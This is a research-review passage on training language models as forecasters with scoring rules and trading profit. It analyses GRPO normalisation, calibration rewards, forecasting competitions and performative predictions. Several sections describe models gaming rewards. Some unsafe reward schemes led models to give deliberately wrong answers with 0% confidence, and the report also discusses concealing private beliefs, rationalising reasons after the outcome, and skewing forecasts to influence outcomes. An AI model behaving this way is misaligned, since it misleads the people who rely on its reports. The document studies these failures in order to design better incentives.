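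What a model learns also depends on what it tries. In their price-setting game, Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B against a rival that repeatedly undercut it. The model learned to match the cuts, and in four of nine training runs this was enough to make a 10% cut unprofitable against a copy of the model. It never learned to start the costly price war that would have deterred the rival, although doing so would have been profitable, because it rarely tried one. When the researchers forced it into price wars during training, it learned to use them, but in three of four runs it did so mostly in situations like those where they had been forced.

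Bluffing in a market also loses money at first, so a model trained on trading profit might not learn to bluff even when bluffing is the best policy. But it could learn to if its training data contained examples of successful bluffs.

### Which agents behave as the theory predicts

A prompted model came closest to matching Kyle's theory. Tran and Yu had several models trade without training them on the task. They described the market in plain words, asked for the highest total profit and showed the last 30 periods, without mentioning competition or punishment. The table shows how much two copies of each model traded in total, as a percentage of the competitive amount.

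| Model | Little noise | A lot of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 228% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, with reasoning | 70% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 99% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 increased its orders in proportion to the noise, as Kyle's informed traders do, so it withheld about as much information as the theory predicts. Its profit was about 10% below the equilibrium level, perhaps because of chance or because individual orders varied around the right size. The result doesn't show how the model arrived at its orders. It may have worked them out from the profits it observed or drawn on descriptions of Kyle's model in its training data. Either way, it adjusted its orders to the market rather than following a fixed habit.

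GPT-5.4-nano traded about a third less than the competitive amount at both levels of noise. Its order sizes resembled a cartel's, but unlike a cartel member, it didn't react when its rival traded harder. Qwen3-8B seems to have ignored the amount of noise, which made it look aggressive in one market and restrained in the other.

None of these agents had a reason to delay, and neither did the Q-learners or the trained language models, because the asset's value changed every period and information from one period was useless in the next. Galanis's agents could have saved a signal for a later round, but they were prompted, not trained on profit, and the more capable ones mostly traded on it at once. So none of the experiments trained an agent on profit in a market where it could save information for later, which is where the theory predicts strategic waiting and bluffing.

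None of them rewarded an agent's stated probability separately from its trades, either. Galanis's agents often wrote their beliefs in private notes, but they weren't rewarded for getting those numbers right. And nobody tested whether a model that had learned to conceal its beliefs in a market would also conceal them when a user asked for its opinion.

Researchers could look for strategic waiting in agents trained on profit by repeating Jian and Sami's comparison of complement and substitute signals, using these agents as the traders. An agent that waits with both kinds of signal is probably waiting out of habit rather than strategically.

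## What do models learn when they are trained on scoring rules?

Several research groups have trained language models to forecast by scoring the models' stated probabilities. The trained models are more accurate and better calibrated than the originals, but these results depend on how the training software uses the scores.

### From a news event to a reward

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, on 5,120 questions about past events. Training works as follows:

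1. Software freezes a collection of news articles at a cut-off date and writes a yes-or-no question about something that only later events will decide.
2. A second language model, which stays unchanged throughout, reads later articles and records whether the event happened. It never sees the forecasts.
3. The model in training reads only articles from before the cut-off, reasons in writing and ends with a probability. The event took place after its original training data ended, so it can't have memorised the outcome.
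4. It answers the same question four times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the four probabilities usually differ.
5. Software gives each answer its log score, subtracts the average of the four, and makes every word of the above-average answers more likely and every word of the others less likely.

On 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.247, barely better than always answering 50%. Training lowered this to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211 without the training.

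Other projects change parts of this loop. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) has the model search for its own evidence and rewards it with 1 minus the Brier score on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses events that haven't happened yet. Its software writes about 2,000 questions a day and updates the model once the outcomes are known.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) replaces the outcome with the current market price. A price is less noisy than a single yes-or-no outcome, but the model then learns to predict the price. If informed traders regularly stop buying launch contracts at 0.60 when the true chance is 80%, a model trained on prices learns to predict 60% and so inherits the error caused by the traders holding back. Training on outcomes could teach it to predict 80%.

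### Five proper rules, five different forecasters

In their later comparison of five strictly proper scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions and tested it on another 965. The questions came from news between July 2024 and January 2026, and the model had to forecast 7 to 90 days ahead. One question was whether André Ventura would win Portugal's presidential run-off in February 2026. They used the same data, number of training steps and settings for every rule.

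Turtel and colleagues used the log, Brier and spherical scores. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(r² + (1 − r)²), where r is the report. They also used two rules that weight the bets behind the score differently. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to bets at low prices, and Beta(8,8) to bets near 0.50.

The table shows the results on the test questions. Turtel and colleagues calculated the calibration error by sorting forecasts into ten ranges and averaging the gap between the mean forecast in each range and the share of events that happened. Tokens are words or parts of words.

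| Training reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

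For comparison, 28.5% of the test events happened, so a forecaster that reported 28.5% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model did somewhat better, and training with the log or Brier score roughly doubled its advantage over that constant forecast.

All five rules have the same best report, but they differ in how strongly they push a model towards it. When an event happens, raising the forecast from 5% to 10% improves the log score about seven times as much as raising it from 50% to 55%, but improves the Brier score only about twice as much. Training on the log score therefore corrects mistaken near-certainty more forcefully. Beta(8,8) corrects it only weakly, because it gives a bet at a price of 0.10 less than a thousandth of the weight of a bet at 0.50. Most of the events didn't happen, so many of the best forecasts were low, and in that range Beta(8,8) hardly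 distinguishes good reports from bad ones. This probably explains why training on it led to poor calibration.

Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate why the forecasts improved. It separates bias (forecasts that are too high or too low on average), noise (variation unrelated to the outcome) and information (variation that tracks the outcome). The table shows how much each contributed, as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score.

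| Training reward | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |

The two models had nearly the same Brier score for different reasons. The log-trained model's answers vary less at random, so it might suit someone who acts on a single forecast. Averaging many forecasts removes much of the noise, so someone who can do that might prefer the Brier-trained model.

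The main comparison used only one training run per rule, so chance may explain some of the differences. When Turtel and colleagues trained the log and Brier versions three times each, the average Brier scores were 0.1651 and 0.1662, a smaller gap than the differences between runs with the same rule. The log-trained models were better calibrated on average, with an error of 0.043 against 0.066, but the worst of them was worse calibrated than the best Brier-trained model. The difference in information and noise persisted across the repeated runs.

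The models also wrote answers of very different lengths. The Beta(8,8) model used about seven times as many tokens as the spherical one, and the Brier-trained model used more than twice as many as the log-trained one. The Brier-trained model may have extracted more information because it reasoned for longer, so the experiment doesn't show that the shape of the rule alone caused that advantage.

### Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread

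*Future-as-Label* uses a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO) that leaves out the last step of the standard score adjustment. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. With a proper scoring rule, this division can make an exaggerated forecast the most strongly rewarded one.

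Suppose the launch has an 80% chance of being on time, and the model's four answers are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The reward is minus the Brier score. The table shows each answer's reward after the software subtracts the group's average. It then shows the mean over many such launches, with and without the division.

| Report | Launch on time | Launch late | Mean, no division | Mean, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
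| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | −0.025 | −0.94 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.005 | −0.11 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.015 | +0.42 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | +0.005 | +0.64 |

Subtracting the average shifts all four scores equally, so 80% still does best. Dividing by the standard deviation changes which answer does best, because the standard deviation is 0.057 if the launch is on time and 0.168 if it is late. This makes a late launch count only about a third as much, relative to an on-time one, as it should. The model is then updated as if the launch had a 92% chance of being on time, so 90% becomes the best of the four answers.

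The distortion also reinforces itself. Once the model's answers cluster around 90%, their scores are about nine times as spread out after a late launch as after an on-time one. The update then favours reports of about 97%.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed this effect with a simple model that chose probabilities between 1% and 99% for 20 categories of question. With division, the model learned to report 99% whenever the true chance was above one half and 1% whenever it was below. Its calibration error was only 0.002 without division.

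They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments to predict whether altering a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy, counting any forecast above 50% as a yes, was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes. They proved that subtracting the average preserves the direction of the expected update and shrinks it only slightly, to seven eighths of its size with a group of eight answers. Division preserves the target only if the scores are equally spread out under every outcome. Otherwise it may make forecasts too extreme or too flat, or shift probability from one outcome to another. The proof treats the evidence the model has read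 as fixed, so it covers only how the model reports on that evidence.

Small changes to the score can also remove its guarantee that honest reporting gives the best expected score. To avoid a log score of minus infinity, Ye and colleagues treated any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when that outcome happened. A model that believes an event has a 0.05% chance then does better by reporting zero, since it gains a little if the event doesn't happen and loses nothing extra if it does.

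### Forecasts that change as evidence arrives

Ye and colleagues studied division while developing AlphaBet, a method for training a model to forecast the same event on several dates. On each date, the model searches a news archive that ends that day, reads articles, runs calculations if needed, and reports a probability for every possible outcome. Once the outcome is known, each report gets its own Brier score.

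Scoring each date separately gives the model no reason to save information for later. In Hanson's market, Alice could profit by waiting because the market paid traders for improving on the previous price. AlphaBet's model is rewarded for how close each report is to the outcome, so a poor forecast today doesn't increase the reward it can get tomorrow. It also has no rival who could use its report first.

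Ye and colleagues trained the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events, with 3,965 combinations of event and date, and tested it on 230 later events. Because many questions had several possible answers, they summed the squared errors over all answers, which gives a Brier score between 0 and 2. Assigning equal probability to every answer scored 0.771.

| Model | Brier score | Most likely answer correct |
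|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.731 | 41.6% |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% |
| Trained on several dates | 0.626 | 50.5% |
| Trained on several dates, with a notebook | 0.630 | 49.3% |

Training on several dates improved early forecasts most. Compared with training on one date, it improved the Brier score by 0.072 when the event was more than 14 days from closing and by 0.017 in the last three days.

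The notebook let the model pass its conclusions and open questions from one date to the next, but it didn't improve the forecasts. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because the training gave the model no credit for notes that helped with later forecasts. The model also had no incentive to hide information from its later self.

In a separate test, Ye and colleagues trained versions with and without division. After 39 training steps, the version that used the Brier score scored 0.673 without division and 0.763 with it, the latter worse than the untrained model. The log score gave a similar result, with 0.687 without division and 0.779 with it. Division didn't significantly change how often the most likely answer was correct, and its main effect was to make the models overconfident.

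Ye and colleagues also distinguish two reasons a forecast can fall short. Suppose the news published by a certain date implies a 90% chance of an on-time launch in half of all cases and a 50% chance in the other half. An agent that doesn't find the decisive article can justify only 70%. This information gap adds 0.04 to its expected Brier score for a single yes-or-no event. If it then reports 80% instead of 70%, a reporting gap adds another 0.01.

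To measure the two gaps, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and gave them to several models that couldn't search. Each of these forecast better with the trained model's articles, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one was better by about 0.06, so most of the improvement was in reporting. The trained model was 0.035 better even with no articles, so part of what it had learned was a better general sense of how likely such events are, rather than a better use of the evidence.

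### Rewarding confidence beside a correct answer

Many questions call for a name, a number or a proof instead of a probability. A model can still state how likely its answer is to be right, and developers can score that confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) has a model answer first, then scores its stated confidence in that answer.

If training also shapes the answers, scoring confidence alone creates a new way to cheat. A model can give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore give 1 point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score of the stated confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states p honestly, its expected reward is

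p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. Some combinations lack this property. The table shows the expected rewards for a hard question on which the model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right.

| Reward | Best answer, 40% confidence | Deliberately wrong answer, 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|
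| Brier score only | −0.24 | 0 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | +0.16 | 0 |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | −0.08 | 0 |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.27 | 0 |

When a model is rewarded for correctness plus the log score, its expected reward is higher for a deliberately wrong answer whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies which reward schemes avoid this problem. With the Brier score, the penalty for misstated confidence must carry no more weight than the reward for a correct answer. In the paper's experiments, models trained on unsafe schemes sometimes learned to give wrong answers selectively, while safe schemes were resistant to this.

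Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. A version rewarded only for correct answers had a calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier score to the reward reduced the error to 0.03, while accuracy stayed about the same (62.1%, compared with 63.0%). Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced the error only to 0.34.

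The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error averaged 0.21 with the combined reward and 0.46 with the correctness reward. When the model answered the same question several times, it could still state high confidence in answers that contradicted each other. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward by also using the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

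### What a calibrated forecast leaves out

A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated but not honest, because it withholds the better answer it could have given.

A forecaster can also be calibrated while hiding what it knows. Suppose an agent reads an article before each launch that shows whether the chance of an on-time launch is 90% or 50%, but it always reports 70%. If 70% of the launches are on time, its calibration error is zero. Its expected Brier score is 0.21, instead of the 0.17 it would get by reporting the probability each article supports, so training on the Brier score discourages this. But someone who sees only the forecasts can't distinguish this agent from one that never found the articles. Ye and colleagues could tell what their model had read because they saved its articles. Even then, a poor forecast could reflect weak reasoning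 instead of concealment.

Better calibration may also have little to do with disclosure. In the comparison by Turtel and colleagues, more than half of the estimated improvement from the log and Brier rewards came from reducing bias. The trained models gave low probabilities more often, and most of the events they were asked about didn't happen. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes correcting a model's forecasts with a separate program, which works better than training the model specifically to forecast. This correction can make the final forecast more accurate without changing what the model discloses.

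A score also covers only the question the developer asked, so an agent can earn the highest expected score for its launch forecast without mentioning a dangerous defect that won't delay the launch.

The same applies to the model's explanation. In the training runs by Turtel and colleagues, the reward depended only on the final probability and the outcome. Suppose one answer reaches 80% by citing a real test report and another by citing a supplier's promise that the model made up. Both get the same score, and if that score is above average, training makes both answers more likely. Accurate reasoning may still lead to better forecasts on average, so training can favour it indirectly. But *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that rewarding single outcomes may teach a model to write reasons that fit the outcome instead of the evidence it had at the time.

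In these experiments, training mostly taught the models to form and express better forecasts. The experiments don't test whether a scoring rule can draw out a belief that a model would otherwise conceal, because the models forecast from public news that the researchers also had, and the reward gave them no reason to hide anything.

No published experiment appears to train the same model on trading profit and on a scoring rule while giving it private information. Gu and colleagues compared scores and profits, but for forecasts that models had already made. *Trading-R1* (2025) trains a language model to choose among five trading signals, from strong sell to strong buy, and rewards it according to how the stock later performs relative to the market. The reward uses recorded prices, which the model's choices can't affect, so the model gains nothing by hiding its belief.

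To fill this gap, researchers could give two copies of a model the same private signals in a market with several rounds, training one on its total trading profit and the other on a separate score for each probability it reports. They would then privately ask both copies for their forecasts. If the profit-trained copy's forecasts were as accurate as the other's, but it moved the price only part of the way to its stated belief, it would be withholding information only in the market. If its private forecasts were also less accurate, the researchers would need a further test to tell whether it had learned to conceal its beliefs more widely or had never learned to forecast well.

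## When do scoring rules also fail to bring out the truth?

In these training experiments, a model's only reward for a forecast was its score, and the forecast didn't affect the event. Human and AI advisers often have other interests, compete with one another, and influence decisions or events. In those situations, even a strictly proper scoring rule can reward advisers for misreporting their beliefs.

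### When the report pays off elsewhere

Suppose a manager's budget grows with the chance of an on-time launch that the manager reports. Raising the report from 0 to 100% would bring the manager m dollars in total, and each smaller rise brings a proportional share. The company also charges the manager k dollars times the Brier score. A manager who believes p and reports r then expects

mr − k[p(1 − p) + (r − p)²],

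which is largest at

r = p + m/(2k),

or at 100% if the formula gives more than that. With m = $20 and k = $100, a manager with an 80% belief does best by reporting 90%. The exaggeration costs $1 in score and brings in $2. To shrink the error from ten points to one, the company would have to raise k to $1,000.

Many outside stakes depend on a cut-off. Suppose a consultant earns a commission if the company books its advertising, which it does when the reported chance is above 70%. If the consultant believes 65%, reporting 71% costs only 36 cents in expected score when k is $100, so a 50-cent commission makes the lie worthwhile.

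A company that knows the stake can cancel it by deducting mr from the manager's pay, or by paying the consultant 50 cents whenever the company doesn't book the advertising. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes compensation rules of this kind, which make an expert indifferent between the decisions its forecast might lead to. But experts with hidden stakes have little reason to disclose them.

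A trading agent that also gives forecasts has an outside stake whenever other people trade on those forecasts. Suppose the agent plans to buy 300 launch contracts tomorrow, and every ten points in its forecast raise tomorrow's price by one cent. Ten more points would cost it $3, so m is −$30. With an 80% belief and k = $100, its best report is 65%. If it instead holds 300 contracts and plans to sell them tomorrow, m is +$30 and its best report is 95%. Someone who knows that the agent trades, but not what it holds or plans, can't tell whether to correct its forecast up or down.

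Raising k to $1,500 would reduce the error to one point, but the company can calculate the k it needs only if it knows the size of the planned trade. Keeping the forecast secret until the agent has finished trading is more reliable. The agent's report then can't affect the prices it pays or receives, so m is zero.

### Asking an agent about its own trade

A company may also want to know how confident the agent is in a trade it has chosen, but paying for the answer can distort the choice of trade. In an example from *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026), people answer a multiple-choice question and also state their chance of being right. Paying for an accurate number can lead an unsure person to choose an obviously wrong answer. Damani and colleagues designed their combined reward to prevent the same trick.

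Paying by price list instead of by the Brier score fixes the problem in this example. With a price list, someone who honestly reports a chance q of being right wins the prize with probability (1 + q²)/2, which rises with q, so the person does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The Brier score pays 1 − q(1 − q) on average, which is as high for an answer that is certainly wrong as for one that is certainly right.

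Pęski and Stewart ask more generally when a payment can make the truthful answer the only best one without changing which action the agent prefers. They prove that this is always possible if the question is how much the agent expects to earn from its action, or how far it expects to fall short of the best action in hindsight. It is generally impossible if the question is whether the result will pass some threshold. Suppose a test asks the same four-option question four times. Someone paid for stating the chance of getting at least one answer right can give a different answer each time and report 100%, even though repeating the most likely answer would earn a higher expected mark.

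The same problem can affect a trading agent. Suppose one position has a 60% chance of gaining $100 and a 40% chance of losing $100, for an expected profit of $20, while another earns $1 for certain. If the company asks for the chance that the position will make money and pays by a price list with a $100 prize, the agent expects to earn $68 from the price list with the first position and $100 with the second. The agent therefore takes the second position, for an expected total of $101 instead of $88. If the company asks for the expected profit instead, the agent also earns more from the price list by taking the more profitable position.

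A question about the launch itself never causes this distortion, because the right answer doesn't depend on the agent's trade. But Pęski and Stewart's results assume that the report doesn't change the payoff from the action, so they don't apply when a forecast moves the price at which the agent will trade.

### Prizes for the best forecaster

Most forecasting competitions rank the participants and reward only those at the top, so a forecaster can gain by misreporting. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters who believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which is a 20% chance by that forecaster's own estimate. By reporting 95% instead, the first forecaster wins if the event happens, which raises the estimated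 chance of winning to 80%. The misreport worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.18, but the prize depends only on rank.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models two forecasters who care partly about their own proper score and partly about beating the other. The more weight they place on winning, the less the score deters exaggeration, and they typically report probabilities more extreme than their beliefs.

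Real competitors think this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to forecast US college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Landgraf built one model of the games and another of what rivals would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) used simulations to estimate how much forecasters gain from such strategies. In a simulated tournament with five questions about quantities, a forecaster who knew the true probability distributions competed against 30 others. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3% of the time when distorting two of the five. Distorting a single forecast helped much less when the tournament had more than about ten questions.

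Another of their simulations had ten yes-or-no questions. Some skilled forecasters changed their answer to the question on which they were closest to 50%, choosing 0 or 100% at random. This group reached the top five most often. Skilled forecasters who reported honestly reached it least often, behind even the unskilled ones, whose wilder guesses were sometimes lucky. A company that hires the winners of a short tournament may therefore be selecting people who exaggerate.

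Competition also discourages people from sharing evidence. Suppose a forecaster has read a test report that raises the chance of an on-time launch from 50% to 80%, and a rival hasn't. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.09 better than the rival's. If the forecaster publishes the report and the rival uses it, that lead disappears, so the forecaster can gain by withholding the report while still stating an honest probability.

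Sempere and Lawsen found that most forecasts on the platform Good Judgment Open had no comments. On Metaculus, nine of the ten highest-ranked forecasters commented on at most 21% of the questions they answered. Writing comments takes time, so these figures don't prove concealment. But one top-ten forecaster reported commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with money prizes, after "realizing that it's better for me not to share".

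### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition without an element of chance can always make honesty strictly best. Such a competition can respond to a forecaster's report in only finitely many ways, while there are infinitely many beliefs to distinguish. They therefore propose a lottery. With n forecasters, each wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

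where the score is 1 minus the Brier score or any other strictly proper score between 0 and 1. A forecaster can't change the others' scores by misreporting, so the best way to raise the chance of winning is to maximise the expected score.

In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster now has a 50.5% chance of winning with an honest report and a 49.4% chance with a report of 95%. An honest report gives the better chance, but the winner is chosen almost at random. With 100 forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed 2%, however good their forecasts are. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other truthful competition picks the more accurate forecaster more often.

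With many events, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. Honest reporting remains the best strategy only for forecasters who think that information about one event wouldn't change their beliefs about the others. That condition would fail for questions about the same election, for example.

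The lottery gets forecasters to state their probabilities honestly but doesn't get them to share evidence. The forecaster with the private test report has a 54.5% chance of beating the rival if they keep it secret and a 50% chance if they publish it. Sempere and Lawsen add that a lottery won't restore honesty if forecasters value the prestige of a high rank more than the prize. They suggest keeping the winners anonymous, possibly with larger prizes to make up for the lost publicity.

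Exaggeration doesn't always make the combined forecast worse. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer in which forecasters share some public information and each has some private information. In that model, the simple average of forecasts is more accurate when forecasters compete than when they report honestly. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better ways of combining forecasts outperform simple averages in practice and can make use of honest reports.

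### Scores that give outcomes unequal weight

A small change in how a platform combines scores can also stop a proper scoring rule from rewarding honest forecasts. Good Judgment Open averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores over the time a question stayed open. If a question closed early because the event had happened, the average covered only the few days before the event, as if they were the whole period.

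Sempere and Lawsen give the example of an event that has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now. If it doesn't happen then, it won't happen at all, but the question stays open for a year. A forecaster reports r for the first two weeks and can safely report 0 afterwards. If the event happens, the early report determines the whole score. If it doesn't, the early report counts for only 2 weeks out of 52. The expected penalty is

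0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²,

which is lowest when r is about 74%. A forecaster who believes 10% should therefore report 74%.

The standard version of GRPO has the same flaw, because dividing by the spread of the scores makes a late launch count about a third as much as an on-time one. In both cases, a proper score stops being proper because it is multiplied by a number that depends on the outcome. Witkowski and colleagues warn competition organisers against a similar shortcut, dividing each forecaster's score by the total of everyone's scores.

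Good Judgment Open could fix its rule by dividing by the time the question was scheduled to stay open. Good Judgment, the company behind the platform, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem. It had raised it during the US government tournament in which its forecasters became known, but other participants voted against correcting it. The company's in-house platform for its best forecasters uses a proper rule.

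Forecasters can create unequal weights themselves if they care less about distant scores. On a question about whether the US government would sue a large technology company, one highly ranked forecaster wrote that a yes would bring many points, while a no would come only after several years, when the forecaster would probably no longer care.

Scoring forecasters by their average can also lead them to skip questions. Suppose a forecaster's average Brier score is 0.16. On a question where the true chance is between 20% and 80%, even someone who knows that chance exactly has an expected score worse than 0.16. The forecaster can therefore expect a better average by skipping the most uncertain questions. Sempere and Lawsen suggest requiring an answer to every question, or scoring people on skipped questions as if they had given the community's median forecast.

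### Advice that decides what gets tested

A company that asks for advice usually acts on it and then sees the result of only the option it chose. Suppose it must choose between two product designs. An adviser believes that design A has a 60% chance of success and design B a 10% chance. The company asks for both probabilities, builds the design with the higher reported probability and charges the adviser the Brier score for that design.

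If the adviser is honest, the company builds A and the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the adviser claims that A has only a 5% chance, the company builds B and the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The false report about A adds no penalty because the company doesn't build A. The adviser's expected score improves because B is almost certain to fail, which makes its outcome easier to forecast.

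Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). Hudson explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025) that they proved no symmetric scoring rule for a single adviser can prevent it if the company always takes the option that looks best. A scoring rule is symmetric if its formula doesn't treat some outcomes as better than others.

Chen, Kash and colleagues solve the problem by having the company choose partly at random. Every option must have some chance of being chosen, and the company divides the adviser's score by the chance of the option it chose. Suppose the company builds the design that looks better 95% of the time and the other design 5% of the time. When it builds the other design, it multiplies the penalty by 20. The adviser's expected penalty then includes the full penalty for both forecasts. The table shows the expected penalty under each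 arrangement.

| Reports for A and B | Company prefers | Always builds the preferred design | Builds the other design 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 10% (honest) | A | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 5% and 10% | B | 0.09 | 0.63 |

Chen, Kash and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will study every topic equally only if every question has some chance of being marked and the assistant gives more weight to questions less likely to be marked.

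Choosing at random means the company sometimes builds a design it expects to fail. With honest advice, its chance of success drops from 60% to 57.5%. The company can choose at random less often, but if it does so only one time in a thousand, it has to multiply the penalty by 1,000. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking a terrible option even occasionally, and that training an AI system this way takes more and more data as the random choices become rarer.

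### Paying the adviser in shares

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid random choices by giving the adviser a share in the company's success. The adviser recommends an option and reports its expected value. The company follows the recommendation and sells the adviser shares in the project at a range of prices that doesn't depend on the recommendation.

Suppose each share pays 1 dollar if the chosen design succeeds, and the adviser can buy a small quantity at every price from 0 to 1 dollar. An adviser who expects success with probability p buys at every price up to p and earns p²/2 on average. That is 18 cents for design A and half a cent for design B, so the adviser recommends A. The number of shares the adviser buys also reveals the 60% belief.

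The bundle of small bets behind the Brier score pays half the Brier reward plus 50 cents if the project succeeds. Because the adviser's report now decides which design the company builds, the extra 50 cents makes the adviser want the better design.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if the company always follows one adviser's recommendation, it can strictly reward honesty only about which option is best and that option's expected value, not about other details such as how much the result might vary. An adviser rewarded for getting those details right would start to favour options whose details are easy to predict.

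The result also implies that a company consulting several advisers must not let them sell the project's shares short, which means betting on its failure. An adviser who sells shares at 50 cents expects to gain 40 cents on each if the company builds design B, and so has a reason to recommend that design.

The shares also have to pay according to what the company values, which is fairly easy to arrange when that is profit and much harder when it is, say, patients' welfare. Hudson raises this objection for AI advisers in particular, because researchers hope to avoid several problems by using AI systems only for predictions, and one of them is having to state human values completely.

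### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some forecasts affect the outcome even if nobody asks for advice. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. If the system reports r, the chance of a run becomes

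r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

Three reports (10%, 60% and 90%) are self-fulfilling, meaning that each becomes the true probability once readers have reacted to it. The table compares them with reports of complete certainty.

| Reported chance of a run | Actual chance after the report | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
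| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Among the self-fulfilling reports, the Brier score gives the best scores to the two that make the outcome most certain. It scores them equally, though under one the bank probably survives and under the other it probably fails. The best-scoring report overall is 100%, which isn't quite true and makes a run more likely than any self-fulfilling report does.

A much weaker influence can also distort a forecast. Suppose the launch team works a little harder when it hears good news, so that each ten-point increase in the forecast raises the chance of an on-time launch by two points. If the forecaster reports 80%, the chance is 80% and the expected Brier penalty is 0.16. If the forecaster reports 90%, the chance rises to 82% and the expected penalty falls to 0.154, the lowest available. The forecaster therefore minimizes the expected penalty by reporting a number eight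 points above the actual chance.

Choosing another strictly proper rule doesn't generally solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every such rule, there are cases where only one report is self-fulfilling but a different report scores better. Under fairly general assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring report is almost never self-fulfilling unless it expresses complete certainty. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) similarly finds that, in two models of how forecasts influence a yes-or-no event, the forecaster does best by misreporting unless the true probability is 50%, even if there is a penalty for misreports that are discovered.

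The size of the error depends on the curve G behind the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues show that it is at most the strength of the forecast's influence times the curve's slope, divided by how sharply the curve bends. For yes-or-no events on which the forecast has limited influence, the company can make the error as small as it likes by choosing a curve that bends sharply enough relative to its slope. They prove this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Even a perfectly self-fulfilling forecast may be bad for the bank.

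Whether an AI system would learn to exploit its influence depends on its training. A model trained on past events can't affect them, so the training doesn't directly reward it for exploiting influence. Hudson lists several ways the behaviour could still arise. A model might search for the report with the highest expected score, developers might keep whichever models are most accurate in use, or a habit learned on past data might have different effects once people act on the forecasts.

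### Scoring advisers against each other

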